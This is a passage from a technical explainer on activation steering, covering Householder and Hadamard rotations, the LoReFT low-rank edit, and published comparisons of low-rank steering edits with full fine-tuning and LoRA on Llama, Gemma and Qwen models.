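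We can build a rotation from a product of Householder reflections, which use the same formula as the swap of two concepts, h → h − 2(w·h)w. Each reflection needs only the d numbers in w. For example, reflecting (3, 4) with w = (1, 0) gives (−3, 4), and reflecting that with w = (0.71, 0.71) gives (−4, 3). Together, the two reflections rotate the activation by 90°, twice the angle between the two vectors w. An even number of reflections gives a rotation, and d reflections can produce any orthogonal matrix. Eight reflections change at most eight dimensions, so they form a low-rank edit that preserves length.

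Some full-rank rotations also take little compute. *QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign. Because of their regular structure, multiplying by one takes about d log₂ d operations, or 106,000 for d = 8,192, instead of 134 million. But that structure is fixed in advance, so a Hadamard matrix can't be fitted to a behaviour the way a product of reflections can.

### Low-rank edits and LoReFT

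The best-known trained low-rank edit is LoReFT, short for low-rank linear representation fine-tuning. It replaces an activation's coordinates in a small subspace with new ones computed from the whole activation. Let R now be a matrix with r rows and d columns, whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Rh gives the r coordinates of h in the subspace, and RᵀRh is the part of h that lies there.
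2. Subtracting that part leaves h − RᵀRh.
3. A second r × d matrix W and a vector b of r numbers give the new coordinates, Wh + b. Adding Rᵀ(Wh + b) puts them in place of the old ones.

The complete edit is

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

For example, let R have the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), let W have the single row (0, 0, 1), and let b = 1. The activation (2, 1, 3) has the coordinate Rh = 2. The edit changes this coordinate to Wh + b = 3 + 1 = 4 by adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives (3.2, 2.6, 3). The activation (2, 1, 0) also starts at Rh = 2, but its new coordinate is 0 + 1 = 1, so the edit subtracts (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gives (1.4, 0.2, 0). The two activations differ only in their third entry, which determines how far each moves along a different direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

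Many of the edits in earlier sections are special cases:

| Choice of W | Effect within the subspace |
|---|---|
| R | Shift by Rᵀb |
| 0 | Every input gets the same level, b |
| kR, with b = 0 | Scaling by k |
| QR, with Q an r × r rotation and b = 0 | Rotation |

LoReFT can represent any matrix whose difference from the identity has rank at most r. Its formula is affine, although *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as supporting non-linear edits. The shift must also lie in the same subspace as the rest of the edit, which a general affine map doesn't require.

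R and W each have rd entries and b has r, so the edit has 2rd + r parameters. With r = 8, that comes to 65,544 for d = 4,096 and 131,080 for d = 8,192. After training, we can store W − R as one matrix, so each token needs about 4rd operations. The next table compares the edits at one layer with d = 8,192.

| Edit | Numbers to store | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Diagonal scaling and shift | 16,384 | 16,384 |
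| Rotation in one plane | about 16,400 | about 66,000 |
| Eight reflections | 65,536 | about 262,000 |
| LoReFT, r = 8 | 131,080 | about 262,000 |
| Full affine map | 67.1 million | 134 million |

In the batch of 32 requests, LoReFT edits with r = 8 at all 80 layers would take 0.7 GB of memory instead of 344 GB. The original version of LoReFT also edits only the prompt's tokens, so it adds no computation per generated token.

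### A task where a fixed vector is not enough

*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tests low-rank edits on a small artificial problem. A network classifies inputs that have several attributes, and the edit has to change chosen attributes. The paper's method, LoReSt, adds a vector that depends linearly on the activation. LoReSt did better than a fixed vector when the activation space was cramped or when the task needed a more complex transformation. On easy tasks, it needed more data than a fixed vector to do well.

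A made-up example suggests why space matters. Suppose an attribute's three values lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the network picks the largest coordinate. A fixed vector works here, because adding (5, 0, 0) always selects the first value. But if a second attribute also uses the first coordinate, adding 5 to it will probably change that attribute too. A low-rank edit can instead set the three coordinates to (1, 0, 0), which changes the first by at most 1.

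Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, report similar experiments in more detail. They made the task harder by packing more features into each dimension, steering more attributes at once, and giving each attribute more possible values. Fixed vectors got worse as the task became harder. The more flexible edits got worse only when data were scarce, but then fixed vectors usually beat them, however hard the task was.

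A fixed vector's failure is therefore not enough reason to train a matrix, which may do even worse with only a few examples. Neither study included a language model or continuous features, so they don't show how many examples a real behaviour would need.

### Steering as an alternative to changing weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it offers a useful standard for how much an activation edit can achieve. Adila and colleagues compare the two for the gated feed-forward block that most current models use. The block computes

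m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

and outputs W_d m, where φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. If training changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes in two ways. The new W_d adds (ΔW_d)m, while the other two matrices change the inputs to the non-linear step by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h.

How much of this an edit can imitate depends on its position:

Adding δ to h before the block changes the inputs to the non-linear step by W_g δ and W_u δ. These changes must equal (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 28,672 equations with 4,096 unknowns, so an exact match is usually impossible. The edit also can't reproduce changes to W_d that make the block write in new directions.

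A sufficiently flexible edit to the block's output can reproduce any change to the block. A LoReFT edit there is the same as a weight update of rank r plus a constant, since it replaces W_d with (I + Rᵀ(W − R))W_d. But editing the block's output can't change what the skip connection carries. Adila and Cooper describe an extreme case in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, where W_d is zero and the block always outputs zero, so any affine edit of that output is a fixed shift.

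An edit after the skip connection acts on the whole residual stream, so it can depend on everything earlier layers have added. However, it cannot treat the skip connection's contribution and the block's output separately, because they have already been summed.

For a fixed vector, the last two positions are equivalent because addition gives the same total in either order. The position matters only when the edit depends on the activation.

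A one-dimensional example adapted from Adila and colleagues shows that neither position is always better. Suppose a block outputs F(x) = max(x, 0) and the skip connection adds x. The inputs −2, 2 and 4 then give −2, 4 and 8.

| Desired outputs | Formula | Reweighting F plus a constant | Affine edit after the skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 6, 12 | x + 2F(x) | Yes | No |
| −1, 2, 4 | 0.5x + 0.5F(x) | No | Yes |
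| −1, 6, 12 | 0.5x + 2.5F(x) | No | No |

The two edits together achieve all three. In a real model, x and F(x) have thousands of dimensions and may lie in different directions. If they do, an edit after the skip connection could separate them.

Adila and colleagues found that the norm of the feed-forward output in a Llama model was only 40–70% of the norm of the full block output. They treat this ratio as the share of fine-tuning's effect that an edit before the skip connection can cover. The ratio confirms that the skip connection carries a large part of the residual stream, but it doesn't measure the share an edit can cover.

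### How close low-rank edits come to fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained edits after the skip connection at every layer and tested them on six tasks covering common sense, mathematics and operations on long lists. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
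| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The rank-8 edits had about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model, roughly a tenth as many as LoRA. They beat fixed vectors in all three models, but had more than ten times as many parameters. The rank-1 edits are a fairer test of whether making the edit depend on the activation helps, because they had only about twice as many parameters as the vectors. They beat the vectors in Gemma and Qwen but not in Llama.

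Fixed vectors failed most clearly on ListOps, the task with long lists, in Qwen. Full fine-tuning reached 77.1%, fixed vectors 65.3%, the rank-1 edit 63.6% and the rank-8 edit 74.0%. This task accounts for more than half of the fixed vectors' average shortfall in that model. But in Llama 3.2 1B, fixed vectors came within 2 points of full fine-tuning on ListOps, so the task doesn't require a richer edit in every model.

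These results fit those of Sinii and colleagues, whose fixed vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics. In an 8-billion-parameter model, their vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total (0.0016% of the model's parameters). Rank-8 edits at every layer would contain about 2.1 million, and full matrices 537 million.

LoReFT did much worse than the new edits in the main comparison, falling short of full fine-tuning by 6.5 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 in Gemma. This may be because the new edits come after the skip connection or because the two methods constrain their matrices differently. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of where to edit from that of how. The methods performed about equally when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11.0% with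 either a linear edit after the skip connection or LoReFT at every layer, and 11.5% with full fine-tuning, with standard errors of about 0.5 points.

The linear edit had a clearer advantage over LoRA in reinforcement learning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 10.2% to 84.3% with the linear edit and to 81.5% with LoRA, which trained 13 times as many parameters.

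Adila and colleagues found that placing a non-linear step between the two low-rank matrices made almost no difference on a common-sense task in Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, and that raising the rank had similarly little effect. Adila and Cooper had earlier subtracted a model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version and found that the differences lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. This gives some reason to expect a low-rank edit to be enough, though the differences could still depend on the activation in a non-linear way.

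Combining an activation edit with LoRA should in theory allow a wider range of changes than either alone, as in the one-dimensional example. In practice, the two tended to learn the same change, so Adila and colleagues constrained their changes to perpendicular directions. The combination was then best or tied for best in five of nine comparisons, but it never led by more than 0.6 points. On one common-sense task with Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 59.3%, while LoRA alone at rank 16 scored 64.3%.
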